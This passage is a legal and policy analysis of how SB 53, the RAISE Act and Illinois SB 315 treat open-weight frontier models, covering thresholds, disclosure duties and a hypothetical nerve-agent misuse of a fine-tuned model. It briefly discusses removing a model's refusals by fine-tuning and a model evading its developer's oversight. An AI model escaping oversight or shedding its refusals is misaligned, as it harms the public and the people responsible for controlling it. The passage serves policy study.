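| Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI | Far above $500 million | Large frontier developer |
| Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models | Far above $500 million | Large frontier developer |
| Startups, such as Mistral in France and Moonshot AI in China | Could be on either side | Depends on revenue |
| DeepSeek | Includes its affiliates' revenue | Depends on affiliates |
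| Nonprofits, such as the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI | Below $500 million | Frontier developer |

The definitions contain no exception for foreign companies, and revenue counts wherever a company earns it. A developer's total includes the revenue of its affiliates, meaning any person or company that controls the developer or is controlled by the same owner. DeepSeek's founder also controls a hedge fund, High-Flyer, so the fund's revenue would count toward DeepSeek's total. It is unclear whether California could enforce the duties against a laboratory with no American office.

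The act does not define gross revenue, which leaves a small uncertainty about whether a nonprofit's grants and donations count. Few nonprofits will come near $500 million, but training a model above the threshold is expensive, and a nonprofit that trained one might have received a very large gift. A drafter who wants to keep nonprofits in the lower tier could count only revenue from sales.

Under SB 53, even a large frontier developer must publish transparency reports only for its frontier models. OpenAI could release a small open-weight model such as gpt-oss without a report, as long as its training compute stayed below 10^26 operations. The whistleblower section is broader. It protects a frontier developer's employees who manage critical safety risks when they report catastrophic dangers from any foundation model, including a small open one.

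Brookings's *What is California's AI safety law?* mentions a worry that companies will stay just under 10^26 operations or structure themselves to keep revenue below $500 million. Counting affiliates together makes the revenue test harder to avoid. The compute test is easier to avoid because a developer can stop training early. SB 53's duties are light enough that few companies would give up a better model to escape them. If a state added a rule that could block releases, an open developer would have a much stronger reason to stop just below the compute threshold.

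### Designs that legislators tried and dropped

New York's legislators first tried to cover small but capable models with a rule about distillation. According to CSIS, an earlier version of the RAISE Act had one tier for models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million, and a second for distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computing. CSIS attributes the second tier to concern about R1, a model DeepSeek released in January 2025 that performed well for a reported training cost of only about $6 million.

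Tying New York's clause to distillation was a mistake, because developers have other ways to make small models powerful. DeepSeek's R1, the model that inspired the clause, may be an example. CSIS calls R1 a distilled model, but Epoch AI says DeepSeek made it by training DeepSeek-V3 further. If Epoch is right, New York would have had to prove that DeepSeek also trained on another company's outputs before applying the clause to R1. Legislators removed the clause and adopted SB 53's thresholds.

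Michigan's HB 4668, which was still at an early stage when CSIS compared the bills in mid-2026, has no compute threshold. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a company must have spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model to be covered. CSIS reads both figures as computing costs. The $100 million test counts spending on failed experiments and earlier models, so a company cannot avoid coverage by citing only the cost of a cheap final training run. It also exempts a university or small startup that spends $5 million on its only model.

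But the $5 million test would cover many models that nobody considers dangerous. A company such as Meta or Google could owe the same duties for a small open-weight model as for its flagship, and might decide the small one wasn't worth releasing. CSIS suggests dropping the $5 million test and letting an official identify the occasional cheap model that deserves attention.

California considered a version of that idea. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* lists changes that narrowed the bill just before it passed. Earlier text set the revenue threshold at $100 million, included foundation models below the compute threshold, and let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. The final amendments raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, excluded those models, and directed the Department of Technology to advise the Legislature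 on changes.

The draft also required the Attorney General to report to the Legislature if smaller developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, and to propose a way to manage it. The report would have been a formal warning, because the draft barred the Attorney General from adding those developers without a new law. This made the Attorney General's role weaker than the European power to designate individual models, to which CSIS compares it. Removing the requirement was still a loss for California, because no official now has to give that warning when the evidence appears.

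Reason Foundation argues that states should define the frontier consistently, following the same national and international standards, so that developers don't face a dozen different sets of rules. Open developers have another reason to want consistent definitions, because they have no practical way to keep published weights out of a particular state and would have to plan for the lowest threshold that any state adopted. A company with a hosted model could instead refuse to serve customers in that state, though it would lose their business.

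### How many models exceed the threshold

Published counts of models above 10^26 differ. Brookings puts the number at zero and describes the threshold as several orders of magnitude above current training runs. CSIS, citing Epoch AI, counted three as of May 2026 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about 15 more between 10^25 and 10^26.

Brookings is wrong on this point. Llama 3.1 was within a factor of three of the threshold in 2024. Epoch estimates that xAI trained Grok 3, released in February 2025, with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and rates that estimate as high-precision. Brookings also writes that the law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which could be true only if each had trained or started training a model above the threshold.

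CSIS's count of three is more credible, but it is less certain than it looks. In a list from about mid-2025, Epoch put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, which would leave it below the threshold. Epoch appears to have inferred that figure from the model's benchmark scores. When it tried this method on models whose training compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would put GPT-4.5 anywhere from 2.9 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26, so it could be above or below the threshold.

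CSIS probably also missed some models. The same Epoch list includes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, an estimate Epoch called speculative. Epoch gave no figure for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, because they use extra computing when they answer, which makes their scores a poor guide to the computing used in training. The list had 33 models above 10^25, while CSIS's figures from a year later add up to about 18. CSIS may have counted only the models with firmer estimates.

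No firm count exists of models above the threshold in December 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. This May 2025 forecast counts only publicly known models and treats all versions from one training run as a single model, whereas SB 53 requires a new transparency report for each substantially modified version. At least one model is almost certainly above the threshold, several more probably are, and the true number could be in the dozens.

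California could settle much of this by requiring each transparency report to state whether the model exceeds 10^26 operations. None of the November recommendations that CalMatters lists would require this or change the threshold. One would make developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, which is a different quantity.

### Whether the threshold misses dangerous open models

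A compute threshold may be least reliable for the models that most worry critics of open release. GLM-5.3 is only months behind the leading hosted models at hacking, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If Z.ai trained it with roughly as much compute as DeepSeek used for V3, SB 53 would not cover it.

A model can be at the frontier in the ordinary sense without meeting the legal definition of a "frontier model". The Assembly committee's analysis names DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples of frontier models. Epoch estimates that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10^25 operations, about a third of the legal threshold, and Epoch's list of models above 10^25 does not include R1.

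Not everyone regards this as a fault. The Legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", many of which publish their weights. Opponents of any state burden on open release can add that covering more models would mostly affect Americans, since a foreign laboratory might ignore the law. Those who think some releases should be prevented will reply that the state has exempted models based on size, even though their danger depends on what they can do. The Legislature partly accepted that concern too, acknowledging in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may require more legislation.

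A compute threshold can miss a capable model that took less computing to train. How much this matters depends on what the law requires. If the law only requires disclosure, the public goes without one report. If it requires safety tests before release and blocks models that fail, it could stop a hosted service while allowing anyone to publish an equally capable model that falls below the threshold.

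#### Leaving the threshold where it is

A fixed threshold covers more models every year because training runs keep growing. In its central projection, Epoch assumes that the largest run grows 4.6 times a year. Starting from Grok 3, the largest run would reach nearly 10^28 operations by early 2027, about 100 times the threshold of 10^26. Developers well behind the frontier would then be crossing the threshold too, including open developers if they scale up in the same way.

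This makes the threshold worse at separating frontier models from the rest, but fewer capable models escape coverage. It is less effective at covering open developers whose progress comes from efficiency. It also adds to the state's workload, since even Epoch's conservative projection is 61 notable models above 10^26 by 2030.

#### Annual review

By January 1, 2027, and annually after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider federal and international thresholds and hear from interested groups, including the open-source community. It must also favor simple tests that developers can apply before training or deployment and that outsiders can verify. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) says that deciding which companies to cover is one of the choices that will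 shape how California manages AI risk for years.

The review may do little to help people who want capable open models covered. The department has instructions to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" and the definition of a large frontier developer focused on well-resourced developers. As training runs grow, these instructions give it a reason to recommend a higher threshold, which would exempt more open models. The department can still report evidence that models behind the frontier are dangerous, because it must assess developments relevant to the act's purposes. But it can only recommend changes, and the Legislature would have to pass a new law to make them.

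A legislature that wants the review to address open models could tell the department to report each year on the most capable models below the threshold. That would revive the warning function of the Attorney General's report without giving any official the power to extend the law.

#### Designation by an official

The European Union combines a lower threshold with official discretion. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Llama 3.1 is above that threshold. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them, manage their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the EU's transparency duties, but lose the exemption if they pose systemic risk.

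The European AI Office can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 floating-point operations. It can consider the model's parameter count, data set size, training cost, benchmark results and reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A panel of scientists can alert the office to a model below the threshold.

Designation would let a state respond to another model like R1 without covering every small developer. But officials may not recognize that an open model is dangerous until people have used it, and by then its developer can't recall it. Several of the European criteria, such as the number of business users, don't help before release. Under designation, a small developer also may not know whether it has duties until after it has acted.

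A state could reduce both problems by designating a developer based on what its last model could do, but applying the duties only from its next model onward. The developer would have notice and wouldn't have to control copies already in circulation. The duties still wouldn't apply to the first dangerous model. To cover that model, officials would need access to models before release, and small developers would need a quick way to ask whether the law applied to them.

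#### Capability tests after a compute filter

The working group advised against using training compute alone. If legislators use it at all, the group thought it would work best as an easy-to-apply first filter for models that deserve a closer look. A law could require every developer above a fairly low compute level to run a standard set of tests of whether its models can help people build weapons or hack. Only developers whose models scored above a set level would have to meet the law's full requirements.

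Setting the filter involves a trade-off.

| Compute filter | Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25) | DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10^24) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | Escapes | Escapes |
| 10^25 | Must take the tests | Escapes |
| 10^24 | Must take the tests | Must take the tests |

Europe's threshold would have missed the model behind R1, so a state worried about efficient open models would have to set a lower one. But the lower the threshold, the more small developers it covers. In May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, and the number will have grown. Most of these models pose no serious danger, but a startup or university might cancel a release rather than pay for testing.

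The state could pay for testing when a developer's revenue is below a threshold, or exempt a model that performs no better on general benchmarks than an open-weight model that has been public for a year. That exemption could wrongly cover a specialized biology model, which can be dangerous even if it scores poorly on everything else. The tests should also cover versions of a model with its refusals removed.

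Capability tests can understate what a model can do, even when developers run them honestly. Testers may miss some capabilities, and users may later improve the model with better tools. Open weights let outsiders check a developer's result, but only after release. A state that relies on that result to decide whether a developer may release the weights would therefore need an independent test beforehand.

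## Writing duties that are met before release

Until a developer publishes a model's weights, it controls the model as fully as a company that only sells access. It can test the model, secure it, document it and still decide not to release it. Most of SB 53's duties apply during this period, so an open developer can meet them as well as any other. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which replaced the RAISE Act's text, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contain the same duties, copied from SB 53.

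| Duty | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework (large developers) | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | How it "handles" the same ten, "in detail" | As in California, from January 1, 2028 |
| Transparency report | Seven items, plus four summaries from large developers | The same | The same, with the summaries in machine-readable form |
| Security of weights | The framework covers "unreleased" weights | The same | The same |
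| Internal-use summaries (large developers) | Every three months, or on another schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state office accepts | Every three months, or apparently on a schedule the state agency accepts |
| Registration (large developers) | None | Renewal every two years | Renewal every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | Yes |

### Publishing weights as a form of deployment

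A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a frontier model. California's definition of "deploy", like Connecticut's, includes making a frontier model available to outsiders for "modification, copying, or combination with other software" as well as for use. People copy and modify downloaded weights, so posting the files counts as deployment. The developer must publish its report "before, or concurrently with" the release, but it doesn't have to seek approval or wait for a reply.

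Giving a model to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so an open developer can send the weights to outside testers before release. Illinois extended this exception to "researching" the model. A developer might then post the weights for everyone under a research-only license and claim that it had deployed nothing. A court would probably consider who could download the files, but drafters could prevent the argument by limiting the exception to named recipients who agree not to pass the weights on.

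All three laws have a larger gap for companies that host a model first and publish its weights later. The report is due when a developer deploys a "new" frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Suppose a company sold access to a model in January and published its weights, unchanged, in June. It could argue that the model was neither new nor modified and that the January report was enough, even if that report relied on filters running on the company's servers. A legislature could close the gap by also requiring a report when a developer first publishes a model's weights.

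New York and Illinois come closer to requiring permission. A large frontier developer must pay a share of the administrative costs and have a current disclosure statement on file before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts but not the model's risks, so the filing works as a registration rather than a license. A large open developer should probably file in both states even if it is based elsewhere, because people there will be able to download its weights.

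The penalty for failing to register has a drafting flaw. In both states it applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term that neither act defines. Only large frontier developers have to file, so the penalty should not reach a New York business that runs downloaded weights, although the clause might seem to cover one if read alone. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) also advises that companies that only use or host other people's models are not frontier developers. Drafters who copy the clause should still name large frontier developers in it.

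### The frontier AI framework

A large frontier developer in California must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The document has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

- using national, international and industry standards;
- setting and assessing thresholds for dangerous capabilities;
- applying mitigations, meaning measures to reduce the risks it finds;
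- reviewing its assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house;
- using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report;
- securing unreleased weights;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure that staff follow the framework;
- managing risks from the company's own use of its models.

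An open developer can address all ten without controlling anyone else's copy. The review before deployment matters most because it is the developer's last chance to prevent harm from a model it cannot recall. In a careful framework, the developer would set a separate standard for publishing weights and not count any mitigation that works only on its own servers, but SB 53 leaves that choice to the developer.

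The California and New York frameworks cover the same ten subjects, but New York's demand for detail gives its officials a stronger basis for objecting to a vague document. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the frameworks identical despite this difference.

Developers must review their frameworks every year. If a company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. For open release, this delay lets a company relax its standard for publishing weights, release a model the next day, and publish the new standard four weeks later, when criticism could no longer undo the release. Drafters could prevent this by applying a relaxed standard only to models released after the company has published the change.

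### The transparency report

Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish seven items:

1. its website;
2. a way for people to contact it;
3. the model's release date;
4. the languages the model supports;
5. the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
6. its intended uses;
7. any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

A large frontier developer must add summaries of four more:

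1. its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model;
2. the results of those assessments;
3. the extent to which third-party evaluators took part;
4. other steps it took to follow its framework.

For an open developer, the seventh item would usually be the terms of its license. The second item gives people who modify the model a way to report problems. All three laws accept a model card, the descriptive document that developers commonly publish with a model, if it contains the required information, so an open developer does not need to prepare a separate document.

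Illinois requires machine-readable summaries to make developers' claims easier to verify. The summaries add little work and would help researchers compare models. The start date is less clear because the National Law Review (2026) lists 2028 for many of the act's duties, but the section on transparency reports applies that date only to frameworks and audits. A developer that releases a frontier model in 2027 would be safer publishing at least the seven basic items.

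New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. A university outside the state would have to publish a report if it released a frontier model in New York. California has no such exemption.

### Testing what a stranger could make of the model

None of the ten subjects mentions changes others might make to a model after its release. A large developer could test its model with the refusals and server filters in place, report a low risk, and then publish the weights without the filters and with refusals that users can remove. The report would accurately describe the model with those safeguards, but few attackers would choose to use that version.

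A useful assessment for an open release has to cover what a capable stranger could turn the model into. Testers should fine-tune it to stop refusing requests, train it further on dangerous subjects, and give it the tools an attacker would use. They should also state the skills and budget they assumed an attacker would have, since a finding that the model is safe from an attacker with $1,000 may not hold for one with $1 million. They should compare the modified model with other public models and with non-AI sources.

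OpenAI published such an assessment for gpt-oss in 2025 and reported that versions with refusals removed and extra training in biology and hacking stayed below its "High" danger level. A similar report would supply the first two of SB 53's four summaries.

The version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) that both houses passed that June already contained a suitable requirement. Large developers had to describe "in detail" how they tested whether a model could be misused, modified, combined with other software or used to create another frontier model in ways that increased the risk of critical harm. They also had to keep enough information about their tests for outsiders to repeat them. Legislators removed this wording along with the rest of the original text, but another state could adopt it without adopting New York's other rules.

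New York might also be able to restore some of it by regulation. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the Department of Financial Services, which will administer the law, may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The department could ask large developers to report how their models perform after modification, though a developer might argue that a duty to run new tests goes beyond reporting.

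SB 53 may already encourage such tests indirectly, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer might violate that rule if it called its open-weight model safe because the model refused dangerous requests, while knowing how easily users could remove the refusals. The rule excludes statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer that tested thoroughly and missed something would have a defense.

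Publishing these tests in full could help attackers, because the training method that exposed a dangerous ability would also work on the released weights. SB 53 allows developers to redact what is necessary to protect public safety, cybersecurity, national security or trade secrets. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An open developer could therefore publish the test results and withhold the training method.

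### Securing weights and reporting internal use

A developer's framework must cover the security of "unreleased" weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by outsiders or its own staff. This duty is compatible with open release because it ends for each set of weights when the developer publishes them. SB 1047 was meant to achieve the same result by referring to models and derivatives under the developer's control, but that left room for argument about whether a published model was still under the developer's control. It is much easier to establish whether the developer has released the weights.

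The security duty still matters to a company that intends to publish its model's weights. If someone stole the weights early, the company would lose its chance to finish its tests and decide against release. The company may also have more dangerous versions that it never intends to publish, such as those it trained for its own risk assessment. None of the three laws sets a minimum level of security, though the company must follow whatever practices it describes.

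Large developers must also send summaries to the state of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. A company may use a model in its research for months before releasing it, and the framework must address the possibility that the model will evade the company's oversight. In California, the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, which must let only staff who need the information see them. The summaries are also exempt from public records requests. They cover only the developer's own use, so an open developer does not have to find out how other people use its weights.

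California lets the company replace the three-month schedule with any other reasonable one if it notifies the office in writing. In New York, the office has to agree to the change. Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that large developers consider negotiating less frequent summaries. Because a quarterly summary might arrive after a dangerous model's weights are already public, a state could require an additional one shortly before any open release.

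### Whistleblower protection

Employees may know about a worrying test result while there is still time to stop a release. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

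Large developers must also provide an internal channel for reporting concerns anonymously, send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Directors who hear about a concern only at the end of a quarter may be too late to stop an open release, so a company planning one would need a faster process.

An employee who sues for retaliation must show that the report contributed to the employer's action. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Courts can also order temporary relief and award attorney's fees. The weakness is that these protections don't cover an engineer who trains a model but has no responsibility for its risks. That engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

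New York has no equivalent section. The RAISE bill originally protected employees and contractors, but legislators removed those provisions before passing it. MultiState reports that the office of Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, believed New York's labor law already covered most or all of the same conduct.

Illinois requires the notice to employees and the anonymous channel. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text, an earlier version of the bill, also lets the state's emergency management agency receive reports, but it leaves out California's special rules on proof, attorney's fees and temporary relief. Illinois defines catastrophic risk only in relation to frontier models, while California's rules cover any foundation model, so an employee worried about a small open-weight model has clearer protection in California.

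### Whether disclosure prevents anything

Americans for Responsible Innovation calls SB 53 a good first step, but it quotes Newsom's own verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough" and objects that the act sets no minimum level of safety. A company could write that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. If it found a serious danger in a model already in use, the act would not require it to reduce that danger. It could also abandon a commitment by publishing a new policy.

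The text of SB 53 mostly supports this criticism. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover but does not require the company's approach to any of them to be adequate. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue does not need a framework, and could publish a frontier model's weights without telling anyone whether it had tested the model.

SB 53 requires a large company to follow what it publishes. If its framework rules out releasing weights when a modified version of the model passes a certain test of weapons knowledge, releasing them anyway would violate the law. The state would have to prove only that the company had ignored its own limit, not that the release was unreasonably dangerous. The published documents would also provide the kind of public evidence that California's working group wanted. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that SB 53 makes companies legally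 accountable for their commitments, but expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Illinois's independent audits partly address that concern.

This accountability works best when a company cares about its reputation and has made precise promises, but the duty to comply also gives its lawyers a reason to make those promises vague. For an open release, the framework has to influence the decision before publication, because later evidence can affect only the next model. A legislature could strengthen the existing duty by requiring each large developer to state which test results would stop it from publishing weights, while leaving the developer to choose the limit.

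### The release ban New York dropped

The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 went much further. Section 1421(2) provided that a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from serious crimes a model committed without meaningful human intervention. "Deploy" also covered the company's own use of a model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance, so the ban could have applied before anyone outside the company had access.

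Bores defended the ban by comparing AI developers with tobacco companies that knew cigarettes caused cancer and sold them anyway. He told WRVO (2025) that companies "shouldn't release their model" when their own tests reveal an unreasonable risk. MultiState also describes the ban as covering models that the developer itself had judged too risky. The ban's text was broader because it did not mention the developer's own conclusions. A court could have found a risk unreasonable even if the company's tests had come out well, and the attorney general could have asked for an injunction to stop a release.

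The bill limited a developer's responsibility for harm caused by other people to cases where the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and a different design, security measure or safety protocol could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The last condition would have protected open developers least, because the attorney general could have argued that keeping the weights on the company's own servers was a reasonable security measure and that the developer failed to take it by publishing them.

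Governor Hochul had until the end of the year to act on the bill. New York governors can agree to sign a bill in return for later changes, called chapter amendments, and Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal almost identical to SB 53, according to City & State (2025). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) describes a draft with the original text crossed out. Hochul reportedly threatened a veto if legislators refused. The compromise kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports but replaced the ban with a requirement that large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments.

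Hochul objected in her signing memo that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That criticism fits a ban based on "unreasonable risk", though she was criticizing the bill as a whole. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a clash between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the result because matching California's law would reduce the patchwork of state rules. None of these accounts attributes the ban's removal to concern about open release.

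A state that wants a ban could write one closer to Bores's description by specifying the tests, including tests of modified versions, and prohibiting developers from publishing the weights of any model that exceeded a stated result. Open developers would know before release whether they could publish, which they could not have known under the "unreasonable risk" standard. Legislators would have to defend their choice of tests and update it as models changed. People who oppose any state burden on open release would still object to the ban, but they could see which models it covered.

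## Writing duties that apply after the weights are public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer see or stop most uses of the model. Slater holds that legal duties in this situation should match what each actor knows and controls. He thinks legislators often write broader duties because they picture a single company that makes a product, distributes it and can control what happens afterward.

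On this principle, several people have duties after a release, because each knows and controls something different.

| Actor | What it knows | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Its own test results, and problems that people report to it | Its servers, its download page and its next model |
| Downstream modifier | What it changed and which data it used | Its own version, until it publishes that version |
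| Company hosting the model | Its customers' accounts and, if it keeps logs, their requests | Access to its service |
| Download site | Who uploaded a model and how often people download it | Whether the files stay on the site |
| Private user | Its own use | Its own copy |

One objection is that developers can partly choose what they know and control. A developer can avoid learning about misuse by ignoring reports, and it gives up control voluntarily when it publishes the weights. People who want to prevent some releases can fairly say that a developer shouldn't escape a duty by making itself unable to perform it. The best time to address the decision to give up control is before release, while the developer can still test the model and keep the weights. To prevent deliberate ignorance, a drafter could build on SB 53's requirement that every frontier developer publish a way for people to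 contact it. The statute could treat a developer as knowing about a problem once a credible report arrives through that channel, without requiring it to search for problems.

### A fine-tuned model under SB 53

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights under a license that lets anyone copy and change them. A startup fine-tunes the model with 10^24 operations to make it better at chemistry, which also weakens its refusals, and posts the new version online. The fine-tuning would take 1,000 modern chips about a month and cost roughly $1.4 million if each chip rents for $2 an hour. A stranger then downloads the startup's version and follows its expert advice to make a nerve agent, which seriously injures 60 people.

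#### Whether the startup is a frontier developer

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model in section 22757.11(i). The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model":

2 × 10^26 + 10^24 = 2.01 × 10^26

The startup's version is therefore a frontier model. The startup could dispute this only by arguing that its fine-tuning made the model too specialized to count as "designed for generality of output", which the definition of a foundation model requires.

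Section 22757.11(h) defines a frontier developer by the computing power "the person has used, or intends to use" to train the model. The startup used 10^24 operations, 1% of the threshold, so it does not appear to be a frontier developer even though it has made a frontier model.

The state could argue otherwise. Subdivision (h) refers back to the "technical specifications" in subdivision (i), which include compute from the original training run, and the act calls for liberal construction. But on that reading, a student who fine-tuned the model for an hour on one chip would also become a frontier developer and would have to publish a transparency report before sharing the result. The Legislature stated in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, so a court would probably prefer the narrower reading. Even if the state won, the startup would only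 have to publish the basic transparency report, report incidents and be truthful about catastrophic risk. The act's civil penalties would not apply to a company of its size.

A bank with $10 billion in revenue could fine-tune the model in the same way and still have no duties, because a company must be a frontier developer before it can be a large frontier developer. But a company that had already trained its own frontier model would have to publish a transparency report if it deployed the fine-tuned version, because that version counts as a new frontier model.

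#### What the company must have assessed

The company is a large frontier developer, so it needed a framework and a transparency report that summarized its assessments of catastrophic risk. None of the framework's ten subjects mentions changes by other people, but the state could argue from the definition of catastrophic risk that the company should have considered them. The definition requires the company's deployment to materially contribute to a disaster arising from an incident involving "a frontier model", which need not be the version the company released. The startup's version is also a frontier model, so a disaster involving it can count among the risks of the original release.

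The risk must be foreseeable, and developers know that people fine-tune open-weight models and remove their refusals. A company that assessed only the unmodified model would therefore leave out part of the risk. But SB 53 does not specify how to test for that part, and the company has no duty to assess the startup's version when it appears online.

Whether the release materially contributed would depend on what the startup changed. If the original model already knew the relevant chemistry and the startup only weakened its refusals, the company contributed a lot. If the startup taught the model the dangerous chemistry from private data, the company could argue that it contributed little, although the startup needed the original weights to make its version.

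#### Who must report the attack

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The startup appears to have no such duty because it is not a frontier developer. The act places no duty on the stranger either.

It is less clear whether the company must report. The company could argue that the startup's version is not one of "its" models, since SB 1047 mentioned derivatives and SB 53 does not. The state could answer that an incident involving a modified copy still pertains to the model the startup copied. The Legislature supported this reading when it wrote in its findings that incident reports help the state monitor what models do after deployment. A company in this position would be wise to report.

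The company could report the attack without monitoring anyone. The 15 days start when the company discovers the incident, so if it learned of the attack from a newspaper on March 3, its report would be due by March 18. If it discovered that the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, perhaps because the stranger still had some of the nerve agent, it would have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The state's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The company could fill in all of this from public information and amend the report when it learned more.

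Members of the public can also report incidents, so the startup or a victim could do so voluntarily. But the office has to review only frontier developers' reports, and reviewing the others is optional. A modifier's report could be more informative than the original developer's, because the modifier knows how it changed the model. A legislature could require the office to review modifiers' reports too.

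#### Whether anyone answers for the modified model

SB 53 does not require anyone to make the modified model safe. The company has complied if it tested its model, followed its framework, described the risks honestly and reported the attack on time. The startup has broken no duty under the act. Prosecutors can charge the stranger, and the victims can sue anyone they consider negligent, since the act leaves other legal duties in place.

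Supporters of open release can defend this result on the grounds that the stranger committed the crime and the law does not usually hold toolmakers responsible for every modification. Critics will reply that punishing the stranger doesn't help the 60 people in the hospital, and that a state that holds nobody responsible for modified models should be more careful about which original models it lets developers publish. SB 53 requires the company to disclose its assessment before release but lets the company decide whether to publish the model, which leaves the dispute unresolved.

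### Other rules for modifiers

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose AI models, anyone who modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing that went into the original. SB 1047 would have set a fixed amount of computing instead. The three rules give different thresholds for the company's model.

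| Rule | Modifier's own computing | Share of the original 2 × 10^26 | Does the startup pass it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 | 50% | No |
| European guideline | More than about 6.7 × 10^25 | 33% | No |
| SB 1047 | At least 3 × 10^25, at a cost above $10 million | 15% | No |

The startup used 0.5% of the computing used for the original model, far below all three thresholds. On its sponsors' reading, SB 1047 would have kept the original company's duties in place for the startup's version. SB 53 gives the company duties for its own release but does not expressly give it any for modified versions.

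The original RAISE bill relied on causation. In the nerve agent case, the company would probably have disputed whether its release was a substantial factor, whether the stranger's conduct was foreseeable and whether different precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm. Neither the company nor the startup could have known the outcome at release. A compute threshold is much easier to apply, though it measures how much training a modifier did, not whether the training made the model more dangerous.

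SB 53's threshold leaves a gap for heavily modified models. A well-funded laboratory could train the company's model further with 8 × 10^25 operations, for about $115 million on the same assumptions, and publish a much more capable model. The laboratory would be a provider under the European guideline and a developer under SB 1047, but it would have no duties under SB 53 unless it had also trained its own frontier model. A legislature could close the gap by setting a lower threshold for modifiers. A fixed number would be easier to use than the European threshold, which is one-third of the original model's training compute, because SB 53 does not require developers to publish that compute figure.

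No reasonable threshold would cover someone who removes a model's refusals for a few dollars. Only the original developer can test for that possibility before the weights are public. A state could require businesses that sell access to a modified frontier model to describe what they changed and report critical safety incidents they learn about, however much computing the modification took. These duties are modest, since both depend on information the business already has. Hobbyists who share a modified model for free would have no new duties, although they too could release a dangerous version.

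### Incident reports about copies the developer cannot see

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Drafters wrote most of these definitions with the developer's own copies of a model in mind, and they work less well for other people's copies.

| Event | Copies the developer holds | Published copies |
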